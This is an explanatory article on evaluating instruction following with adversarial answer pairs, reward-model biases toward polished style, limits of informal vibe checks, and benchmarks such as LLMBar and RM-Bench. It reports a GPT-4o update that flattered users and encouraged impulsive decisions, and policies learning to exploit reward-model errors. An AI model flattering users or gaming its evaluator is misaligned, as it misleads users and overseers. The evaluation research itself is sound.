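# Testing instruction following with adversarial answer pairs, and the limits of vibe checks

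## What does it mean to test instruction following with pairs of answers?

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do everything a written instruction asks. Researchers use answer pairs to test whether machines can recognise it. Each pair consists of one instruction and two answers, one of which the test's makers have labelled as better. In an adversarial pair, the worse answer looks more attractive. Developers now rely on automatic evaluators to compare and train language models, and adversarial pairs show whether an evaluator checks answers against the instruction or just favours polished ones.

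Suppose a user pastes in a news report about a town council and asks for a two-sentence summary with no opinion. One answer reads: "The council voted six to three on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library in March. The closure will save about 240,000 pounds a year." The other reads: "Happy to help! Here is a clear look at the council's decision. **The vote:** councillors chose by six to three to close the Elm Street library in March. **The saving:** the town will keep about 240,000 pounds a year. Sadly, it will be a real loss for local families." Both give the vote and the saving correctly. The second is friendlier and easier to scan, but it breaks both of the user's requirements by running to five sentences and ending with an opinion. Someone who forms an impression of a model from a handful of such answers, which developers call a vibe check, may well prefer the second.

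The second answer has surface appeal, meaning tone, length, formatting and fluency that make an answer look good whether or not it does what the user asked. Surface appeal is not a fault in itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers train chat models, shows two replies to a question about sleeping better, one a plain sentence and the other a long reply with headings and lists. The question sets no limit on length or format, and many people would rightly choose the long reply. Surface appeal becomes a problem when the more appealing answer is not the one that follows the instruction, as in the library example.

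Researchers measured instruction following separately from overall quality well before anyone built adversarial pairs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they evaluated InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They had contractors rate the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 7. The contractors also marked, yes or no, whether the answer failed to follow the instruction and whether it satisfied any constraint in the instruction, such as a limit of two paragraphs.

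The last piece of an answer pair is the gold label, the benchmark's record of which answer is right. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the adversarial benchmark LLMBar, in which each item is written as $(I, O_1, O_2, p)$: an instruction, two outputs, and a label $p$ that is 1 or 2. The paper requires the labelled answer to be objectively better, because a label that records someone's taste is a poor standard for judging an evaluator. In two earlier collections of human preferences, annotators agreed with one another only 66% and 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An evaluator that disagrees with such labels may reflect a different preference rather than an error. On a sample of 80 LLMBar items, agreement between annotators was 94%. Those annotators belonged to the research team, though they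 had not written the items, and a less careful reader would probably do worse, although anyone can check a requirement such as writing two sentences.

### Writer, judge and reward model

The library summary can expose a failure in three systems. The writer, which researchers call the policy during training, is the language model that produces answers. It fails if it writes five sentences when the user wanted two. A judge is a language model prompted to compare or grade answers, and it fails if it picks the five-sentence answer. A reward model learns from human or machine preferences to give any answer a numerical score, and it fails if it gives the five-sentence answer the higher score.

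Judges and reward models both evaluate answers, but in different ways. A judge reads the instruction and both answers in one prompt, then picks the better answer, often after writing a short explanation. The order of the answers can affect its choice, so Zeng and colleagues query each judge twice, swapping the answers, and report positional agreement, the share of pairs on which the judge makes the same choice both times. A reward model usually reads the instruction with one answer at a time, so there is no order to swap. In the standard design that Lambert describes, a reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number.

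Adversarial pairs test the judge and the reward model directly. They test the writer only indirectly, because both answers exist before the test begins. Testing an evaluator is called meta-evaluation. Zeng and colleagues say they made the right answer hard to identify and did not try to make the instruction hard to carry out. A model could write flawless two-sentence summaries and still, when prompted as a judge, choose the warm answer with the bold labels, so its score as a judge is not an estimate of how often it would follow the instruction itself.

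Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark RewardBench in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. They observe that popular tests of finished chat models evaluate the reward model only indirectly. A chat model may be good because of its original training or its data, even if the reward model used to train it was mediocre.

### How a score reaches the writer

The main link between evaluator and writer is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used RLHF to train a model to write short summaries of Reddit posts, a task close to the library example. They started with a model that could already write summaries, then took three steps, which developers can repeat.

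1. Collect preferences. People read a post with two summaries of it and chose the better one. The team released about 65,000 such comparisons.
2. Fit a reward model. The team trained a second model to predict which summary the people would choose.
3. Train the policy against the reward model. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely.

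No person reads the summaries in the third step. Whatever the reward model scores highly, the policy learns to write, whether or not a careful reader would have approved. Stiennon and colleagues put one restraint on this. The reward that the policy actually receives is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the post, $y$ the summary and $r$ the reward model's score. The fraction compares how probable the summary is under the current policy $\pi$ with how probable it was under the starting model $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy varied. It also stops the policy from drifting into kinds of text that the reward model never saw in its own training, where there is little reason to trust the scores.

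Length affected the results even in this early experiment. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, and length differences explained about a third of the advantage that the larger model trained on feedback had over its counterpart trained only on examples. After a correction for length, people still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, about five points less than before. A longer summary can be better because it covers more of the post, but a reward model trained on such choices can learn to favor length even when a user wants two sentences.

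RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, rather than a reward model, checks the answer. A program could easily count the sentences in the library summary, but deciding whether "sadly" amounts to an opinion is harder to automate, and requirements of that kind still need a reward model or a judge. Lambert notes that many developers also use language models instead of people to create preference data, in which case a judge's bias toward warm prose passes into the training data.

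An evaluator can also change what users see without any training. In best-of-N sampling, which *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines formally, the writer draws $N$ independent answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. A larger $N$ raises the expected score but requires more computation. Because the writer's weights don't change, *RewardBench 2* (2025), a successor to the 2024 benchmark, classes the method with techniques that use extra computation when answering. Rejection sampling, a related method, also trains the writer on the highest-scoring answers.

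More samples help only if the reward model ranks them properly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, warns that a larger $N$ makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Suppose, for illustration, that the writer produces the polished five-sentence summary one time in ten, and the reward model always scores it above the plain one. With a single sample, the user gets a disobedient summary 10% of the time. With the same writer, the figure rises to 34% with four samples and 81% with sixteen.

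### From scores to probabilities

A reward model's score has no unit, and its meaning comes from a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Give every item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$. The probability that someone prefers $i$ to $j$ is then $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Reward models may output any number, positive or negative, so researchers write the strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the score. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

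$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

with $\sigma$ as the usual name for this S-shaped function. To train the model, developers take pairs in which $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the average of

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and grows as the ranking goes wrong.

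Suppose the reward model scores the plain, correct summary in the library pair 1.2 and the warm one 2.0. The difference is −0.8, and $\sigma(-0.8) = 1/(1+e^{0.8}) \approx 0.31$, so the model gives the right answer a 31% chance of being the preferred one. If the training data list the plain summary as chosen, the loss is $-\ln 0.31 \approx 1.17$. Equal scores would have given a loss of 0.69, and swapping the two scores would have given 0.37. The slope of the loss determines how strongly each pair changes the model. Its size is 0.69 per unit of score for the wrong ranking and 0.31 for the right ranking with the same margin, so training corrects a mistake more than twice as strongly as it reinforces a success of equal size.

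Only the difference between scores matters. Scores of 11.2 and 12.0 would give the same 31%, so a score of 2.0 for a summary means little on its own. An answer pair instead tests which of two answers to the same instruction scores higher.

The 31% predicts a person's preference, and the formula has no term for whether the answer followed the instruction. If the people in the first step of RLHF preferred the warm summary, the data would list it as $y_c$, and the same two scores would give the low loss of 0.37. A reward model can therefore fit its training data well and still fail on adversarial pairs.

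### Accuracy, and what lies below 50%

Benchmarks mostly set the probabilities aside and count wins. A reward model wins a pair if the right answer gets the higher score, and its accuracy over a set $D$ of pairs is

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and $y_c$ is now the answer that the gold label marks as right. The size of the margin drops out. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, a benchmark that varies the style of answers on purpose, give an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment on quantum superposition. A reward model gave a correct explanation 4.48. It gave a version with one word changed, which made it false, 4.47. That is a win, by a hair. A longer version of the false explanation scored 4.66, and the pair became a loss.

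Random guessing scores 50% on average. A judge that always picks the first answer also scores exactly 50% when the test shows each pair in both orders. Positional agreement distinguishes them, since it is 50% for random guessing and zero for the judge that always picks the first answer. The highest accuracy a model can reach depends on the labels. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had not learned from with 69.6% accuracy. On data like that, 70% is close to the best a model can do, but on pairs with objective gold labels it means the model chose the worse answer nearly a third of the time.

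An evaluator that cannot tell the answers apart scores about 50%. To score much lower, it must pick up a real difference between them and prefer the wrong answer because of it. The clearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who wrote each right and wrong answer in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. This let them compare the same contents in different styles. One leading reward model of the time chose correctly in 89.0% of pairs when the right answer had the more elaborate style, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Another fell from 88.4% in the first case to 33.1% in the last. Since the contents did not change, style must account for the fall. The first model's 46.6% is near chance only because it is an average over four subjects; the model scored 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code.

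Scores on small sets are noisy. On 92 pairs, pure guessing will score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times in twenty. Some benchmarks also favor pairs that judges get wrong. Zeng and colleagues discarded candidate pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right, which lowers the later scores of ChatGPT judges by design. Liu and colleagues did not choose their pairs based on the evaluators' mistakes, so their figures are safer evidence that style itself sways evaluators.

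A developer also can't repair a below-chance evaluator by reversing its choices. On one set of 92 adversarial pairs, Lambert and colleagues found a model that chose correctly only 17.4% of the time, far below what chance would explain. Reversing its choices would raise that score to 82.6%, but it would lower the model's score on ordinary pairs, where the better-looking answer is more often the right one, from 74.0% to 26%. In training, such a model does more harm on the adversarial cases than choosing at random would. Random errors cancel out over many examples, while a reward model that prefers the five-sentence summary four times in five steadily pushes the policy towards writing it.

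## Why is trying a model by hand not enough, and what does it still catch?

Most people choose a language model by typing in some requests and forming an opinion of the answers, without first testing it on labelled pairs. This vibe check takes minutes and uses the tasks the person cares about, which a public benchmark may not contain. But it has no fixed prompts, gold labels or count of successes, so the person can prefer a polished answer without noticing that it ignores the instruction.

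### What people do when they try a model

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from sites such as X and Reddit about trying models by hand, which they call vibe-testing. Of these, 82% said they had vibe-tested a model, and 86% of those who answered the question had at some point found a model much better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested. These figures don't describe the general public, because nearly half the respondents called themselves experts in AI or machine learning, almost all the others had a technical background, and people who never try out models had little reason to respond. The 86% also includes anyone who had seen such a mismatch even once. Asked how closely their impressions matched published results, on a scale from 1 to 7, half the respondents chose 5 or 6.

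Nearly three-quarters of respondents try tasks from their own work, 65% compare models side by side, 49% check tone or personality, and 45% give vague instructions on purpose to see how the model responds. Only 39% run the same prompt again to see whether the answer stays the same. About half improvise their prompts each time, and 10% keep a consistent set. Most therefore can't tell whether a new model does better than an older one on the same questions.

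The team also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They used two language models to pull out each informal test and checked the results by hand. A footnote says they chose those two models by vibe-testing. Based on the survey and the comparisons, they defined vibe-testing as a practice in which people adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answer. The first part includes the type of task, its real-world setting, how vague the request is and how tight its constraints are. The second includes correctness, clarity, tone, fit with the person's work, and friction, meaning that the model is hard to steer.

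This scheme has no separate category for instruction following. An ignored constraint could count against correctness or add to friction, and either way it affects the same overall impression that a pleasant tone does.

Itzhak and colleagues then tried to automate both halves. Their program takes a short description of a user, rewrites standard coding problems in that user's voice, and asks language-model judges to compare two models' answers according to that user's priorities. If only one answer passes the problem's tests, that answer wins. Otherwise, the judges' preferences decide. For a beginner who wants clear explanations, GPT-5.1 beat the older GPT-4o in only 9% of comparisons on the original prompts, but in 94% on the rewritten ones. It won 8% when the prompts were reworded neutrally, so rewording alone does not explain the jump.

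The likely reason is that the judges wanted answers suited to a beginner, but the original prompts never mentioned one. The team noticed that GPT-5.1 often gives short, solution-focused answers by default, and the judges chose against it for that. Once the prompts asked for beginner-friendly answers, GPT-5.1 gave them. People who vibe-check a model can easily make the same mistake, leaving requirements out of the prompt and then blaming the model for missing them. The experiment is only a first attempt, though. The rewritten prompts changed length, context and requested style at once, and the team's small check against human annotators was inconclusive on those prompts.

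### Surface appeal wins votes

Early in 2023 several teams trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the copies came close to the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens (word fragments), mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. For each of 255 new prompts, they showed crowd workers one answer from ChatGPT and one from a copy, without saying which was which. Seventy-one workers took part, three per pair, and they judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

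Results on fixed tests were very different. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before it learned from the ChatGPT conversations and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. Tests of general knowledge and programming showed no gain either. The copies had picked up ChatGPT's manner. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time. When ChatGPT itself answered a second time, it used a list in 83% of cases. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, about two reinforcement-learning algorithms, the copy produced an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT did, but its content was completely wrong.

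The raters were right that the copies stayed on task far better than the models they started from, and the paper reports a real improvement in following instructions. But the raters missed factual errors, which a reader can't detect without looking things up. A broken word limit is easier to spot, so the study is strong evidence that impressions miss hidden errors and weaker evidence that they miss broken instructions. The models in the study are long out of date, but the weakness it exposed is in the readers, and newer models write more persuasively than those copies did.

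Asking far more people does not solve this problem. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, introduced a public website, Chatbot Arena, where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. The Arena is in effect a huge collection of vibe checks. In August 2024 its operators added a correction for surface appeal called style control, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula for paired comparisons. If $s_{ik}$ is the amount of style feature $k$ in model $i$'s answer, the chance that a voter prefers $i$ to $j$ becomes roughly

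$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\Big(r_i - r_j + \sum_k \beta_k\,(s_{ik} - s_{jk})\Big).$$

The features are the answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Style control fits their weights $\beta_k$ and the models' scores $r_i$ to the votes together. If voters reward length, its weight is positive, and the part of a model's success that comes from length no longer raises its score. The correction moved several models in the ranking. GPT-4o mini, a small model whose high rank had surprised many developers, fell, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. But style control corrects only for the features it counts, so it doesn't remove the effect of a warm or flattering tone. It can also overcorrect, since a longer answer sometimes wins because it contains more information.

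In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with an Arena rating that put it in second place. The rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, and it wrote long, chatty answers full of emoji. Developers could download a different version, which ranked below competitors many months older when the Arena tested it. The votes for the experimental version were presumably sincere, but Meta had found out what voters like and tuned the model to provide it.

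### Readers disagree with each other

Even a careful reader who ignores formatting may form an impression that doesn't match anyone else's. Zeng and colleagues contrast LLMBar's rate of human agreement with two low rates, 66% and 63%, from readers who were choosing by overall preference. The 66% comes from Dubois, Li and colleagues' *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for simulating human feedback, and is how often one person's choice matched the majority vote of three others.

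Zheng and colleagues found similar disagreement on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. They recruited 58 judges, mostly graduate students, to compare answers from six models. Two judges agreed 63% of the time on the first part of each question, where chance agreement is 33% because judges could also call a tie. When the team left out ties, agreement rose to 81%. On the second part, agreement was 67% with ties and 82% without them. Much of the disagreement, then, was over whether either answer was better, but when both judges picked a winner, they still picked different ones about a fifth of the time.

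Many of these opinions were also not firm. When a human judge disagreed with GPT-4, the team showed them GPT-4's reasoning. The judges called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

Differences of taste are not mistakes, so someone choosing a model for personal use can trust their own taste. But a developer choosing a model for other people is only one annotator, and evidence like *AlpacaFarm*'s suggests that other readers would agree with that annotator's choice only about two times in three. An objective requirement makes agreement much more likely, as the 94% agreement on LLMBar shows.

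### Twenty prompts are too few

A vibe check seldom runs to more than a few dozen prompts, and simple arithmetic shows how little these can establish. Suppose model A really is better than model B and would win 60% of comparisons in the long run. A developer compares them on 20 prompts. The chance that A wins ten or fewer is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{10} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{20-k} \approx 0.24.$$

The better model fails to win about a quarter of the time. Half of those cases are ties, and the worse model wins the rest. With 100 prompts, the better model fails to win about 3% of the time.

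That calculation assumes the reader always recognises the better answer. If the reader picks the wrong one a fifth of the time, A's expected share of wins drops to $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 56\%$, and the chance that it wins ten or fewer out of 20 rises to 37%. More prompts can make up for random errors like these, but not for a consistent bias towards superficially appealing answers.

Rare faults are harder still to catch. Suppose a model adds an unwanted opinion to 2% of its summaries. The chance that 30 summaries all come out clean is $0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$, so a developer who reads 30 will miss the fault more often than not. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer needs to read 149 summaries, the smallest $n$ for which $0.98^n \le 0.05$. Even then, the developer learns little about how common the fault is from seeing it once. To tell reliably, by the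 usual statistical standards, whether a new version had doubled the rate to 4%, the developer would need more than a thousand summaries from each version.

These figures assume that the prompts are a random sample of what users will ask, which improvised prompts aren't. A developer who knows where models tend to go wrong can do much better than random sampling by testing those cases, but one who tries the same familiar requests each time will do worse.

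### One good answer can hide an unreliable model

A model gives different answers to the same prompt at different times, and a small change of wording can also change its answer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their benchmark has 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting objects in a picture or obeying a strict formatting rule. The prompts come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants that might rename the people involved or reorder the clauses. The team ran each prompt six times on 18 models and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

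The top five models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, which required all 16 answers to be correct. Small gaps between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 on the stricter measure. Someone who asked each model a few questions would probably see no difference between them.

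Which extra checks would help depends on the pattern of a model's errors. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its mistakes fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right about 70% of the time, since $0.978^{16} \approx 0.70$. It did so 92.4% of the time, so its mistakes must cluster on a few prompts that it gets wrong nearly every time. A tester would learn little about this model by rerunning a prompt it got right, and more by rewording the prompt. Other models are less steady. Averaged over all 18, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model always failed and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

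Rewording matters because success on one prompt is weak evidence that a model will succeed on similar prompts. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the prompt families with any failure had exactly one failure among their four prompts. A developer who tried one prompt at random from a family with a single failure would have a 75% chance of missing it.

These numbers exaggerate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed. Misread images also account for 73% of the wrong answers. On families of text prompts, the top nine models got all 16 answers right between 83% and 97% of the time. That may be good enough for a user who reads every answer, but it's less reassuring for a developer who plans to run thousands of documents through the model without reading the answers.

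### The update that felt "slightly off"

The evidence so far favours fixed tests, but in April 2025 OpenAI's fixed tests missed a serious fault, though its vibe checks had shown signs of it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering them, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

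OpenAI had run several kinds of check before the release. Offline evaluations tested the model on fixed sets of prompts about mathematics, coding, personality and other topics. Safety evaluations tested mainly for direct harm from malicious users. In A/B tests, a small group of real users tried the new version, and the company looked at how they rated and used it. Experts inside the company also spent considerable time talking to the model. OpenAI calls these sessions vibe checks, but they are far more thorough than a few improvised prompts. The testers design model behaviour for a living and know the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave.

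OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model looked good, and users in the A/B tests liked it, but some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concern against the other results and began releasing the model on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

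The testers had noticed a symptom but had not diagnosed the problem. Sycophancy had come up in earlier discussions at the company, but nobody flagged it in these sessions, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. The company's release checks also didn't include a test for sycophancy, so no one had a way to find out how serious the problem was.

The decision rested partly on user approval, which was also an impression, so this case doesn't show intuition beating measurement. An A/B test of this kind counts how many people like a model, and people tend to like a model that agrees with them. The same preference had entered the training through a reward OpenAI had added, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A larger number of quick judgments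 from users therefore outweighed those of a few experts who had spent time with the model and knew what it was supposed to do. Chatbot Arena has the same weakness because it also relies on quick judgments from users.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and reliability, as grounds for stopping a release, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision and let some volunteers try certain updates early. It also promised to improve its offline evaluations and to add tests for sycophancy, the problem its vibe check had caught, to its release process.

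Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post on OpenAI's account, thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, was more sympathetic to the people who made the decision. He estimates that a release like this involves hundreds of measurements. With that many, researchers can easily believe they have measured everything, and they are trained to prefer measurements to gut feeling. Lambert thinks RLHF will always need a "qualitative eye", because no reward captures everything people want from an assistant.

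Lambert's essay also contains two reasons to be cautious about vibe checks. First, people at leading labs often use clever prompts or special versions of a model, so their experience may differ from an ordinary user's. Second, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answer. In a vibe check, one person nearly always does both.

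In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog at Columbia University, writes that experts may notice subtle changes that benchmarks miss, but it isn't clear that their judgments are stable or a good guide to how risky an update is. People's sense of what is appropriate shifts as they get used to the models. The GPT-4o case can't settle the matter, because it is a single case that became famous after the testers turned out to be right. If testers complained about every release, their complaints wouldn't help identify the bad ones. To know how far to trust their unease, we would also need to know how often they had felt it about updates that proved harmless, and OpenAI gives no figure for that.

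### Is a vibe check good enough for most developers?

Many working developers defend vibe checks on more practical grounds. They say that nearly everyone relies on them, whatever they admit in public, and that this is fine for most purposes. A good test set takes a lot of work to build. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI at Tesla, has said that evaluations took up about a third of his time there. A developer with a small application may know exactly what a good answer looks like and can switch models in an afternoon if the current one isn't good enough. They also see far more than 20 prompts over several weeks of daily use.

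Evidence suggests that standard benchmarks leave out things users care about. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) found that qualitative traits measurably affect how people judge models. For coding, *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between suggested pieces of code. Its rankings correlate only weakly, and sometimes negatively, with scores on popular benchmarks that check whether code works. A developer might well have chosen better by trying the models by hand than by relying on those benchmarks.

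Trying a model by hand is enough as long as someone reads the answers and a bad one does little damage. The developer will eventually run into the faults that matter through daily use. It is not enough when nobody reads the output. A company that processes thousands of complaints overnight won't notice that 2% of the summaries contain an invented opinion. In RLHF, a reward model that passed a casual inspection can go on rewarding the wrong answers for a whole training run. Even a developer with a small application will need a fixed set of prompts to check whether a new version of the model has made anything worse.

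### Turning impressions into tests

Part of a vibe check can be written down and checked automatically. Zhong and colleagues did this for code, in a paper earlier titled *Vibe Checker*. They observe that working code can still differ from what the user asked for. In their simplest example, a user asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers using a `for` loop. One answer uses a loop, while the other uses recursion, where a function calls itself. Both return the right numbers and pass the usual tests, but only the first follows the instruction.

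To build the benchmark, the team started with more than 800 rules from Ruff, a program that checks Python code for errors and poor style. They merged overlapping rules, dropped niche ones and removed most of those that a capable model already followed more than 90% of the time. They also added some instructions about documentation outside the code. The final set had 30 instructions, such as keeping lines under a certain length or limiting the number of branches in a function. A small program checks each one and returns pass or fail. The team then added five instructions to each of 2,195 existing coding problems and tested 31 models.

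When five instructions came in a single prompt, Claude 4 Opus followed all of them on 46.75% of the practical programming tasks, the best result of any model tested. The best result on contest-style problems was 40.95%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. On practical tasks, Claude 4 Opus followed a lone instruction 89% of the time. If the instructions were independent, it would have followed all five about 55% of the time, so the lower result suggests that they also interfered with each other. Putting five instructions in one prompt also reduced the share of practical problems that the models solved by about 6% on average, relative to the original prompts. When the team gave the instructions one at a time and asked for revisions, the models followed more of them but broke the code more often, and the share solved fell by about 9%. A person who glances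 at the finished code would have trouble seeing either effect.

Zhong and colleagues also wanted to know whether their scores had anything to do with human preference. They took the models' ratings from the coding section of Chatbot Arena, which draws on more than 800,000 votes, and compared them with a weighted average,

$$\text{score} = \alpha\,\text{IF} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{Func},$$

where IF is the rate at which a model followed a single added instruction and Func is the share of the original problems it solved. A mixture matched the votes better than either part alone. On practical tasks the best weight on instruction following was 40% when they compared the ratings themselves and 70% when they compared only the order of the models. Instruction following alone predicted that order better than working code did. On contest problems, working code was the better predictor.

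This correlation between models doesn't show that voters were checking instructions. The voters never saw these 30 rules, and a model that keeps to a line limit may also be better in other ways that people like. The researchers also picked the weights after seeing which ones fitted best. Still, the result suggests that some of what programmers call a good vibe overlaps with something a program can count. Itzhak and colleagues object that the method leaves out qualities such as whether an explanation is clear, because no program can check them. A human reader or a judge still has to assess those.

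*Humanity's First Exam* turned impressions into a test in a similar way. Kelly and colleagues began with posts on X and Reddit in which users showed off silly mistakes by new models. Each post was a vibe check, chosen because it was funny, and showed only that a model had failed once. The team sorted the mistakes by the skill involved and wrote new prompts for each skill. They had four people attempt every original prompt and dropped those that fewer than three could solve. They could say how often each model failed only after adding variants and repeated runs.

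A developer can do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose the developer reads a few summaries of council meetings and feels that the model is taking sides. The next step is to write down the requirement ("two sentences, no opinion"), gather at least 150 varied reports, and count how many summaries break it, preferably without knowing which model wrote them. The count will show whether the feeling was right. If it was, the developer can use the same reports to test the next version and use the failures as wrong answers in adversarial pairs. The developer still has to read summaries by hand, because a test for opinions will not detect when the model starts getting the vote count wrong.

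## How are adversarial pairs built?

The hard part of building an adversarial pair is the wrong answer, which must tempt a careless reader but be plainly wrong to a careful one. LLMBar, which Zeng and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, has 419 pairs. Of these, 100 come from earlier collections of human preferences and form the Natural set. The team used four methods to make the other 319, which are adversarial.

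| Subset | Pairs | Source of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | An existing preference dataset, sometimes after editing |
| Neighbor | 134 | A stronger source's answer to a similar instruction from the same dataset |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to a similar instruction that GPT-4 made up |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, told to write an unhelpful answer that looks correct |
| Manual | 46 | The researchers themselves |

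### Making the Natural pairs objective

The team drew random pairs from AlpacaFarm and from LLMEval², which combines 15 older preference datasets. They read each pair and threw out those whose answers followed the instruction equally well. For example, one instruction asked for a single yes-or-no question, and the answers were "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?" AlpacaFarm lists the lunch question as better, but both answers follow the instruction, so the preference can only be a matter of taste.

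Zeng and colleagues fixed other pairs by editing them. One instruction told the model to invert the sentence "The trees were covered with snow." One answer negated the sentence, and the other swapped its nouns to give "The snow was covered with trees", which AlpacaFarm lists as better. They reworded the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion. Neither answer followed the new instruction, so they replaced the second with "Covered with snow were the trees."

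The Natural pairs have been edited too heavily to be a random sample. The editing removed close calls and ties, so a judge will probably do better on the Natural pairs than on the ordinary pairs they came from.

### Answering a different instruction

For the Neighbor subset, the team took an instruction $I$ from a dataset $D$ and looked in the same dataset for one that resembles it but needs a different answer. A sentence-embedding model turns each instruction into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar the instructions are, up to a maximum of 1. The neighbour is

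$$I' = \underset{I'' \in D,\ \mathrm{sim}(I,I'') < \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{sim}(I, I''),$$

the most similar instruction whose similarity stays below a threshold $\epsilon$. Suppose the threshold were 0.9 and three candidates scored 0.96, 0.84 and 0.50. The rule would skip the 0.96, which is probably a paraphrase with the same correct answer, and pick the 0.84. An answer to the 0.50 instruction would be so far off topic that almost any judge would reject it.

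A weaker model then answers the true instruction, and a stronger source answers the neighbouring one. The weaker model was a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. The stronger answers were already in the datasets, written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, ChatGPT or a person. This gap in ability makes the wrong answer appealing on the surface. If one model wrote both answers, they would look about equally good, and the pair would test only whether a judge notices that one is off topic.

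The more polished answer in the Neighbor pairs is usually the wrong one, so a judge that picked short, plain answers could score well without reading the instruction. Anyone using these pairs should therefore also check the judge's score on the Natural pairs.

The paper's appendix follows one instruction through the whole process, a request for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The neighbour, from the same dataset, is "How do you calculate the surface area of a cube?" LLaMA-7B answered the true instruction with "144". The stored answer to the neighbour explains the method in two sentences and gives the formula $6s^2$, but it never gives the area of this cube. The pair passed the automatic filter, and the researchers then checked it by hand. The correct area is $6 \times 4^2 = 96$, so they changed 144 to 96 and kept that answer as the better one.

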